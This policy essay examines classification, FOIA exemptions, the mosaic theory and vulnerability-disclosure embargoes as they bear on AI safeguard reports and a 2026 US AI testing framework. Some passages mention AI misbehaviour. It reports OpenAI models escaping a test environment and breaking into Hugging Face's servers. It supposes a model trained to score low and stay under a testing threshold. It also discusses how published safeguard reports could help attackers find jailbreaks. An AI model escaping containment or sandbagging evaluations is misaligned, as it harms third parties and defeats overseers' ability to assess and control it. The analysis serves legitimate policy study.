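Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for most classified information. The Department of Justice notes that the Trump and Biden administrations kept it. The department's FOIA guide lists four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The US government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall within one of the order's categories, which include intelligence methods and weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. Finally, it must be information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

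Information is classified as Confidential if its release is expected to cause "damage", Secret if the damage would be "serious" and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official making the decision must be able to describe the damage, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. The President, the Vice President and agency heads can classify information and can delegate this authority in writing. Most employees who mark documents as classified are repeating a decision that one of these officials or their delegates has already made.

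The second condition matters most for AI. The government's own test results clearly meet it. A safeguard report that a company writes about its own product may not, even if an agency holds a copy. The agency might then need to protect the report under one of the unclassified regimes.

To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the clearance application. Investigators then look at the applicant's background, including debts, foreign contacts and criminal history. Normally, only US citizens qualify. A company that wants to keep classified documents also needs approval for its premises. Staff must read the most sensitive intelligence in a secure room built to prevent eavesdropping, and leave their phones outside.

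Classification is meant to end, whereas the nuclear rules don't guarantee an end to protection for most SGI. The classifying official sets a date or event for declassification, usually within ten years and at most 25. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an exception applies. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular document sooner and can appeal to an interagency panel. But even after ten years, a test of today's AI models would be mainly of historical interest.

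The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to avoid embarrassment. Someone who is allowed to read a document can challenge its classification and appeal to the same panel. That is better than the process for SSI, in which TSA makes the final decision on its own markings.

### A public text with a classified annex

If only a small part of a document is classified, the order directs officials to put that part in a separate addendum whenever practicable. Congress does something similar with intelligence spending. The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2014 is a public law, but its limits on each agency's spending and staff are in a classified schedule cited in section 102.

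The President and the appropriations committees received the schedule, and the President could pass the relevant parts to the agencies, whose finance offices needed them. Everyone else could read the powers and limits in the act itself, which was mostly what a citizen worried about surveillance needed. The government later published one total, $50.5 billion for the national intelligence programme that year.

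An AI safeguard report could follow the same pattern, with the conclusions and test scores in the public text and the working jailbreaks in the annex. But readers of the public text would have to trust that it fairly summarized the annex. In October 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons alongside a longer classified estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public paper had left out many of the doubts and dissents in the classified one. The public paper had also dropped phrases such as "we judge", so some judgments read like facts. Someone who can read both parts of a safeguard report should therefore confirm that the public part does not overstate the evidence.

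### Information that is secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act has a much stricter rule for nuclear weapons. Information about how to design, make or use them, or how to produce weapons material, is secret as soon as someone creates it and stays secret until the government declassifies it. No official has to decide that a particular document is dangerous. The rule even covers a weapon design that a physicist works out at home without government money.

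Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. Its appeal is that it can cover private researchers, whose work the executive order mostly can't. But Mark and Scher expect a serious First Amendment challenge, arguing that free speech protections cover academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

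A rule that stopped researchers from publishing would be a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher also think an agency would need a new law from Congress before it could act.

Courts have never settled whether even the nuclear rule passes this test. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A ban on publishing jailbreaks would be narrower than a ban on AI research, but it would face the same objection if it applied to an independent researcher who had found a jailbreak. The harm would also be hard to call irreparable if the developer could block the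 jailbreak within days.

### A secret test for AI models

The government has taken a more limited step. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, such as the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

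The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult several other officials, including the head of CISA. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

These tests measure what a model can do, whereas a safeguard report describes what stops people from misusing it. A more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards, but if the threshold is secret, readers of a safeguard report can't tell whether the government thinks the model is dangerous enough to need special protection.

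The same section called for a voluntary framework, which it did not describe as classified. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order says that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing.

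Developers may still feel pressure to take part. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive on June 12 that led to the worldwide suspension of two of the company's models within 90 minutes. The department relied on export-control powers it had never used in this way. It first restored access to one of the models for trusted partners, whose names it did not publish, and lifted all the controls on June 30. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the whole arrangement as licensing in practice.

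The government's other AI testing may have become less open too. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its test findings. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's previous agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either.

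### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents. The official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" information to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On August 4, the White House went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft (Forlini, 2026) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

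Some of it soon leaked. According to Axios's sources in *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the government's review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

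None of these reported details would obviously help an attacker. The logging rule resembles ordinary security advice, and a company deciding whether to release an open model would benefit from knowing about the exclusion. Companies not invited to the meeting had to rely on the press.

Five Democratic senators had already asked for a public framework. They wanted an unclassified answer to their questions within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A coalition that included Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute called for publication in September, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

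### The lawsuit and the 30 records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. The group said it wanted the text of the framework, the terms for taking part, the names of the participants and the rules for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmarks or the threshold.

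The complaint argues that the information would soon lose its value because developers release new models every few weeks or months. It contrasts the government's secrecy with the response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report and outside evaluators published their own analysis. Protect Democracy argued that the people working on this problem couldn't know whether the government's review tested for it.

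Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it also reached an agreement with the government that month. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, replied that it would release nothing. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, and it claimed that no part of any of them could reasonably be separated out and released. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index:

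| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's case for withholding is strongest for the draft order. The index says the draft includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority, and Exemption 5 protects that kind of advice. But the draft is the only record the government identified of the framework's legal authority, so withholding it leaves the public without one. An official could explain the legal basis in a public statement without releasing the advice.

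The case for withholding the messages is mixed. The government says it derived the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which is a commercial reason for withholding them and fits Exemption 4. There may also be a security reason, because a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would show a thief where to look for it. But neither reason explains why the government couldn't publish the criteria for choosing partners.

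The claim for the framework itself looks weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified records, and in August the White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Perhaps the document includes some of the classified threshold, or officials classified it later. After a FOIA request, they may classify records only one document at a time and with a senior official's involvement. The letter warns of "grave damage to national security", which is close to the wording of the standard for Top Secret. It is hard to see how that could apply to all seven pages when the White House had already gone through the framework with a group of companies.

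The other two exemptions raise similar doubts. The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the 2015 information-sharing act, which protects what companies share about cyber threats, but officials wrote this framework. Exemption 5 normally covers the government's internal deliberations, but the framework was a finished document that outsiders had seen. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which may be its better argument because that privilege can protect finished documents.

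By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims. A judge who hears the dispute will consider it afresh, and the agencies will have to justify their secrecy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained these rules in an unrelated FOIA case. Judges often defer to officials' predictions about national security, but the judge could still order the release of the harmless parts.

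### Who checks the NSA?

There are good reasons to keep some of the testing secret. If the NSA published its test questions, a developer could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. The questions might also reveal unfixed software flaws that the agency knows about. Published results could show a foreign intelligence service which models would be most valuable to steal. Developers may also share an unreleased model more readily if they expect the government to keep quiet about it.

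The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding sensitive details about these models could become targets. That risk supports both strict controls on the details and limiting what the government collects to what it needs.

These arguments are strongest for the test questions, and weaker for the general kinds of skill that the NSA tests and for the number of models it has assessed. The threshold falls in between. Publishing the exact score would make the threshold easier to game, but the NSA could describe in words what a model has to be able to do to cross it. Outsiders could then argue that the threshold is too high or too low.

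Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the order, as Liu reads it, lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but it doesn't require any of them to repeat the tests or agree with the result.

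Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. The centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have government contracts.

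This is a practical way to catch technical errors without publishing the tests, but it would do less about the concentration of power. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds many of these centres, so an assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test is poor. It would help if the centres reported their disagreements to Congress as well as to the NSA. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would address part of Protect Democracy's complaint whatever the court decides.

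### Who is left out

A clearance requirement excludes most of the people who would normally check a claim about AI. Academics and independent safety researchers rarely have clearances and can't get them without a sponsor. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at a research group that studies the power of AI companies, said in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". A critic can still read the order, but can't show that a particular test is too easy.

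Small developers are at a disadvantage too. Campus Technology points out that the largest companies already have security teams and government contacts, while smaller ones may struggle with a classified evaluation or not know when the framework applies to them. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners.

State lawmakers are in a similar position. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists a declaration supporting the lawsuit from Josh Becker, a California state senator. A state can require developers to write safeguard reports, but its officials may have no way to learn whether the NSA considers a model dangerous.

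Citizenship is another barrier, because many AI researchers in the United States, including some who build safeguards, are foreign nationals. If the NSA found a dangerous capability and classified the details, the engineer best able to fix the problem might not be allowed to read them. Foreign governments can sometimes receive classified information under agreements with the United States, but Axios reported that it was unclear whether any could become trusted partners.

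Members of Congress don't need a security clearance to see classified information, because they hold elected office, and neither do federal judges. Their staff do, however, and a senator with no technical training may struggle to understand a classified test report if her AI adviser isn't cleared to read it.

Even a reader with a clearance can't publish what she learns. She may raise a concern inside the government or with the intelligence committees, but telling a reporter could end her career and lead to prison. A clearance also doesn't guarantee access, as the Diablo Canyon ruling showed.

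The government can avoid some of these problems by writing an unclassified version of the evidence for the people who need to act on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, did this when it helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear misuse. It prepared a list of warning signs that Anthropic's technical staff were allowed to read. The NSA could do the same for a developer whose model had crossed the threshold, by describing the dangerous skill and leaving out the test that revealed it.

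## When can harmless facts be withheld because they reveal something together?

An unclassified summary can be safe on its own and still help an attacker who combines it with other documents. Agencies sometimes withhold harmless facts for this reason, and lawyers call the argument the mosaic theory.

In *The Mosaic Theory*, civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010) says the idea that harmless facts can reveal something together is uncontroversial as a statement about the world. But people usually offer it as an argument, often for secrecy. Used that way, it needs a limit, because almost any fact could help someone who already knows enough.

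### Rules with a limit

Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) limits when officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items. Under section 1.7(e), the compilation must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not. That association or relationship must also meet the order's usual standards for classification, including expected damage to national security.

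Suppose a military base has a phone list with each guard's name and staff number, and a rota with staff numbers and posts but no names. Together they show where a particular guard will be on Tuesday night, which neither shows alone. Officials could therefore classify the pair under section 1.7(e) if they could also explain the damage disclosure would cause. They could not use that section to classify a folder of press releases merely because it is convenient to have them in one place.

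Under section 1.7(e), officials consider what a collection of items reveals. The mosaic theory is broader because it lets an agency withhold a single item on the grounds that an adversary might have other information to combine it with, even if the agency doesn't know what that information is.

The nuclear check on decontrolled documents, in section 73.22(h) of the eCFR, also covers only combinations with "other unprotected information" that would disclose Safeguards Information. A vague worry that a saboteur might find the document useful isn't enough to withhold it.

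Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) used a looser version of this argument in February 2026. Someone had asked for the security documents behind its assessment of the BWRX-300, a small reactor design. ONR provided links to its own assessment reports but withheld nine other documents. ONR's *Security documentation on the GE Vernova Hitachi* (2026) gives as one reason that adversaries "may combine information to identify vulnerabilities". ONR didn't say which information it meant, or whether the risk applied to all nine documents. It may not have needed the argument, since it also relied on commercial interests and on an exemption for information given in confidence.

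### What judges have accepted

American judges have mostly accepted mosaic arguments without asking for much detail. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), an early example from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War claimed that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. They wanted the government to confirm or deny this.

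Much about the NSA's programmes was already public, including that the agency had put the names of about 1,200 Americans on its watchlists and sent about 2,000 reports to other agencies. But the government refused to say whose messages it had acquired. It relied on the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit.

The court explained how even a yes or no about whether the NSA had intercepted a plaintiff's messages could help a foreign organisation. If the organisation had written to several of the plaintiffs and learned which of them had been intercepted, it could compare the circuits they used and work out which ones the agency was monitoring. Judge Roger Robb compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces. The court gave the government "utmost deference" and required only a reasonable danger that an answer would expose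 military secrets. The plaintiffs could not prove the interceptions, so their claims about them failed.

The trial judge had ordered the government to answer about one of the programmes, in which the NSA collected telegrams entering and leaving the country, because so much about it was already public. The appeals court overruled him. When it later declined to rehear the case, a judge who had wanted a rehearing objected that the panel had neither weighed the interest in disclosure nor assessed the government's claim for itself, according to the D.C. Circuit's *On Petition for Rehearing En Banc*.

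The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1985, in a case about MKULTRA, the CIA's research on controlling human behaviour. Some of the researchers had secretly given people drugs such as LSD, and at least two people died. Two requesters asked the CIA who had done the research. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinions, the CIA released the grant proposals and contracts, along with the names of 59 institutions that had agreed to be named. It withheld the names of 21 other institutions and all 185 private researchers.

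In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources" protected by statute. The mosaic argument was for withholding the names of their institutions, because someone who knew the field and learned that a certain university had taken part could often deduce which of its scientists had done the work. The argument is fairly strong because the CIA could say what the secret was and how the extra fact would expose it.

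But the Court went further than it needed to. It said the CIA's director, unlike judges, knew "the whole picture", and that his decisions deserved "great deference". It also said that releasing 59 names didn't oblige him to release the other 21. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought the Court had simply adopted the CIA's sweeping definition of a source. He pointed out the agency could have relied on Exemption 1, under which judges check whether officials have classified a record properly.

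The broadest ruling came after the September 11 attacks. During its investigation, the government had detained more than 700 people on immigration charges, others on criminal charges, and an undisclosed number as witnesses. Prompted by reports of mistreatment, civil liberties groups asked for the names of the detainees and their lawyers, and the dates and places of arrest, detention and release. The government released the names of those facing criminal charges but withheld most of the other information. It relied mainly on the part of Exemption 7 that protects law-enforcement records if their release could reasonably be expected to interfere with an investigation.

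In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the government could withhold the names of people detained in the September 11 investigation and the names of their lawyers. Judge David Sentelle accepted that a single name might look trivial but thought a complete list would help al Qaeda map the investigation. The lawyers' names could be withheld because reporters could call the lawyers and rebuild the list. The groups seeking the names replied that terrorists probably knew which of their members were in custody. The court said it could not assess that, and that official confirmation would be valuable to terrorists anyway.

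Judge David Tatel dissented. He agreed that some of the information deserved protection but wanted the government to explain what each kind would add. A government official had conceded that some detainees had nothing to do with terrorism and knew nothing useful, and Tatel asked what a terrorist could learn from their names. He pointed out that a list of detainees left out everyone the government had merely questioned. If the government detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, terrorists relying on the list would focus on the wrong city.

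According to Tatel, the government's evidence gave no reason for withholding the release dates. Anyone with both the arrest and release dates could work out how long the government had held people, perhaps in violation of their rights. The public also needs to combine facts, and withholding them under a mosaic claim can stop the public as easily as it can stop an enemy.

### Pozen's criticism, and a stricter ruling

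David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the theory in 2005. According to the abstract in freegovinfo.info's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he accepted the theory as essentially valid but argued that agencies applied it too broadly and in ways nobody could disprove. If an agency says that a harmless fact might complete an unknown picture, a requester can't show that no such picture exists. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *Sum of Its Parts*, the presenter said that Pozen considered the theory especially prone to abuse "by its very nature". Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims more closely. According to Just Security, agencies made such claims more often after 2001.

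The best reply to Pozen is in *Sims*. The Court observed that merely explaining why a fact must stay secret can give information to a foreign intelligence service. An agency that publicly named the missing pieces might complete the mosaic. This difficulty is real, but it is a reason to give the explanation in private, as Tatel had suggested the government do in a sworn statement for the judge.

A later case put some limits on the theory. FBI staff fill in forms called "search slips" when they look for records under FOIA. The FBI had refused to release any slips from the past 25 years for requests about its investigations. The law lets the FBI tell a requester that certain highly sensitive records don't exist, and a slip could reveal that they do. Withholding only the sensitive slips wouldn't solve this, because someone who asked for 50 slips and received 49 could tell which request involved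 such records.

In January 2016, in *Shapiro v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took the problem seriously but rejected the FBI's policy of withholding the slips. He explained that a mosaic claim is about whether particular records would do harm when read with others. The FBI admitted that most of its slips would do no harm even then, but wanted to withhold them as a "haystack" to hide the few that would. In the latest year, the Justice Department had used its power to deny that records existed in only 145 of the requests it processed, or 0.23 percent, so the FBI would have withheld hundreds of harmless slips for each sensitive one.

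In March 2017 Moss accepted a narrower claim from the FBI and let it withhold particular slips that were part of "a complex mosaic" about current operations against domestic terrorism, a subject that had attracted a huge number of requests (Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017)). As Lawfare put it, the agency could make such claims case by case. Moss still called the FBI's burden "modest", so the two rulings narrowed the range of records an agency can withhold more than they raised the standard of proof.

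The FBI once tested the theory itself in an exercise called Operation Mosaic, which its director, William Webster, described in an article published in 1982. He explained how someone could learn about sensitive FBI sources by combining released records with later releases or personal knowledge, according to FindLaw's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. Ryan Shapiro, one of the requesters in the search-slip case, asked for records about the theory. In 2019 an appeals court sent part of that dispute back because the FBI hadn't sufficiently explained its decisions (Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2019)). An exercise like Operation Mosaic would partly answer Pozen, because the agency's claim would look weak if capable people had the disputed fact and still couldn't find the secret.

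### A thousand possible configurations

Such an exercise should measure how much the facts together narrow an attacker's search. Suppose a defence has one of 1,000 equally likely configurations, and an attacker has to find the right one. Three facts about it might become public. Each fits one fifth of the configurations, and the facts are independent, so each one leaves a fifth of the configurations that fit the others. One fact leaves 200 configurations, two leave 40 and all three leave 8.

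The attacker tries the remaining configurations one at a time:

| Facts known | Configurations left | Average attempts needed | Chance of success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | About 500 | 1% |
| 1 | 200 | About 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 40 | About 20 | 25% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 or 5 | 100% |

The third fact rules out only 32 configurations, while the first rules out 800. If the attacker can try as many times as she likes, the third fact saves her about 16 attempts and hardly matters. But if an alarm locks her out after ten attempts, the third fact raises her chance of success from one in four to certainty. How much a fact helps therefore depends on what the attacker already knows and how often she can try.

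The result changes if the facts overlap. If all three describe the same feature in different words, the second and third add nothing, and 200 configurations remain. If half of the configurations that fit the first fact also fit the second, 100 remain after both, and an independent third fact reduces them to 20. Facts can also reinforce each other. For example, only ten configurations might fit both of the first two facts, instead of the 40 that simple multiplication would give.

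Whether withholding a fact helps also depends on what is already public. If the attacker can find the first two facts in a newspaper, withholding the third leaves her with 40 possible configurations instead of 8. But if she can find the third there too, she can narrow them to 8 whatever the agency does. Withholding it would then only keep it from people who hadn't looked for it, and an attacker is likely to have looked.

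This suggests testing any mosaic claim by how much the disputed fact adds to what is already available. The agency has to identify the secret it is protecting and the other facts an attacker could obtain. It then compares what the attacker could do with and without the disputed fact, and asks whether the difference is large enough to meet the legal standard of harm. It can give the details to a judge or a vetted reviewer in private. An agency usually can't count real configurations this neatly, but even a rough estimate gives critics something to dispute.

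The CIA's claim about the 21 institutions would probably pass, because naming a university narrows the possible researchers from a whole profession to a few departments. The government's claim about the detainees' release dates would fail on the evidence it gave the court.

### Cheaper combining

Language models can now do some of the work of combining facts, which used to require a patient analyst. The clearest recent evidence comes from research on identifying people who write anonymously. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, published in February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used models to extract clues from ordinary posts, search for possible matches and compare the best candidates. In their most successful test, they identified 68 percent of the people, and nine in ten of their identifications were correct. The best older method identified almost nobody.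 They also found that a model with internet access could match work that would take a human investigator hours.

Tianshi Li found something similar in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), using interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without names in December 2025. With widely available models and web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, and in some cases could identify the scientist.

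Identifying a person is easier than reconstructing a defence, because people leave many traces online and an investigator can often check a guess. Neither study tested whether a model could work out an alarm layout or a classifier's design. But both weaken the assumption that scattered facts are safe because nobody has time to collect them.

This supports more secrecy because a fact that only a foreign intelligence service could once have used may now help an amateur. An agency might reasonably withhold facts it would have released ten years ago. But it also makes some secrecy futile. If a model can infer the third fact from documents that are already public, the attacker has 8 configurations left even if the agency never releases that fact. The agency also can't take back what it published years ago.

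Both arguments can be right about different facts. When facts are easy to combine, a new fact is more dangerous to release, but there is less reason to protect one that people can already infer. The test also becomes easier to run. An agency could give a model everything public about a site, with and without the disputed sentence, and compare how close it gets to the secret. If the model failed even with the sentence, that wouldn't prove the sentence was safe, since a better model might succeed next year. But if it succeeded without the sentence, that would be good evidence that withholding the sentence achieves little.

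### A series of safeguard reports

Developers of AI models publish safeguard reports repeatedly, so an attacker can compare them. Suppose a developer reports in June that it has started checking long conversations for signs of misuse. If its February report listed every check and this wasn't among them, the two reports together show that the earlier version of the model had a gap. The gap matters mainly if some customers still use that version.

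Flaws that the developer has fixed can also reveal a pattern. Three reports in a row might each describe a different fixed jailbreak that relied on unusual formatting. An attacker might then guess that the classifiers handle such formatting poorly and look for a fourth. The nuclear rules address a similar risk by directing officials to consider "trending analyses" before disclosing corrected defects.

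Under the test, the developer would have to ask what the attacker can learn without the reports. She can send requests to a public model and see which ones it refuses. If she can try hundreds of formats in an afternoon, publishing the pattern saves her little time, and the developer should probably publish it because other developers and researchers could learn from it. If the developer closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, her position is closer to that of the attacker with ten attempts, and the pattern could help her a lot. The developer would also have to consider what rivals, researchers and government testers have published, because an attacker can read their reports too.

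There is usually little reason to withhold overall scores. A series of them might show that a developer's classifiers catch a smaller share of attacks each year. This could persuade an attacker to choose that model over a rival's, but it wouldn't tell her how to beat the classifiers. Regulators and the public would also want to know about the decline. A developer that withheld the scores because they "might form a mosaic" should have to say, at least to a vetted reviewer, which other facts, combined with the scores, would reveal a method of attack.

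To apply the test over several years, a developer needs a record of everything it has already released. Otherwise each new report looks harmless, because staff assess it as if an attacker knew nothing else. If the developer must leave at least 40 possible configurations to stay safe, it can publish any two of the three independent facts but not all three. It should pick the two that help readers most, because it can't take either back to make room for the third.

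## Would embargoes on software flaws work for AI safeguards?

An AI developer that finds a weakness in its safeguards has to decide when to publish it as well as how much to reveal. Software companies usually settle the timing with an embargo, an agreed period in which the people who know about a flaw keep it secret while someone fixes it. Most embargoes have a deadline, unlike the nuclear rule on corrected defects.

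### From report to public advisory

This process is usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Suppose a researcher discovers that a video player will run an attacker's code if someone opens a certain file. She privately reports the flaw to the company and explains how to reproduce it. Its engineers confirm the flaw, work out which versions it affects and write a patch. After releasing the patch, the company publishes an advisory telling users what was wrong and which version to install. Researchers often hold back the full technical details for a few more weeks, because attackers could use them against anyone who hasn't updated.

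If the company stalls, the researcher publishes at the deadline anyway. If it never answers, she can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the company. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time.

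CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline for publishing software flaws in October 2000 (CERT/CC (2000)) and still uses it. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if fixing it means changing a technical standard. Before publishing, it generally tells trusted people who can help with the fix, and sometimes tells operators of critical infrastructure at risk.

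Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, gives companies 90 days to release a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, a company that releases a patch in time gets another 30 days before the team publishes details, so a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, has similar rules in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

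| | Normal deadline | If attackers are using the flaw | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably shorter | Negotiable |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | 14 days if a patch is on its way |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days | 14 days if the repair is progressing |

Google Project Zero (2019), in an explanation it has since updated, says Google's researchers let companies choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 96.9 percent of the team's reported flaws within its deadline or the grace period. These figures come from the team that sets the deadline, and companies may have become faster for other reasons too. Still, the figures are strong evidence that a 90-day limit is workable for software.

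In July 2025 Project Zero added a public notice to its embargoes. Within about a week of each report, the team would name the company and the product and give the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The notice is mainly for companies that build the faulty component into their own products and may not know they will soon need a patch.

The notices also show the public which companies are late with fixes, without revealing how to exploit the flaws. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five were in Google's own products, and the oldest dated from March.

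### Meltdown and Spectre

An embargo is harder to keep when many companies must fix the same flaw. The best-known case involved Meltdown and Spectre, weaknesses in computer processors. Processors save time by doing some work before they know whether they will need it, and Project Zero found that a malicious program could exploit this to read other programs' data, including passwords. The chipmakers couldn't fix the weaknesses on their own, because operating systems and cloud services also needed changes.

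| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2017 | Project Zero tells Intel, AMD and Arm | 0 |
| August 30, 2017 | The normal deadline passes | 90 |
| December 26, 2017 | An AMD engineer's public message hints at the flaw | 208 |
| January 2, 2018 | *The Register*, a technology news site, reports a serious flaw in Intel chips | 215 |
| January 3, 2018 | Google and others publish | 216 |
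| January 9, 2018 | The planned publication date | 222 |

Google rarely allows this much time. Google Project Zero counts only ten extensions of this kind among 2,103 cases.

Intel told members of Congress in February 2018 that it had informed only companies that could help protect users. It had not told US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, before the news came out. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in January that Intel gave early notice to the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, among others. DigitalOcean, other smaller cloud companies and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system had to catch up after the news broke. CERT/CC didn't know either. Its first public note advised people to replace their processors, but it soon changed the advice to installing updates.

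The embargo ended early because part of the repair was visible. The developers of Linux, an open-source operating system, work in public, and outsiders noticed them quickly adopting a large change that slowed computers down. The AMD engineer then wrote on the developers' mailing list that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and hinted at the reason. Reporters and researchers put these facts together, much as the mosaic theory predicts. By January 3 some researchers had reproduced the attack, so the embargo had little left to protect.

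Publishing in August, without the long embargo, would have exposed nearly every computer in the world with no patch available. Intel said it knew of no attacks during the seven-month embargo. But two other teams found Meltdown independently before January, so a capable attacker could have found it too. The extra time didn't guarantee a good repair either. In late January, Intel told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

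Project Zero now normally refuses to share its reports with other organisations that a flaw affects. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

### More flaws than repairs

People who set a disclosure deadline assume that someone has time to fix the flaw before it passes. That assumption became less safe in 2026, when AI models began finding flaws much faster than people could check and fix them. The clearest figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Outside partners, who also use the model, at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, but Anthropic loosened that rule in May, according to Quartz (2026).

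Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
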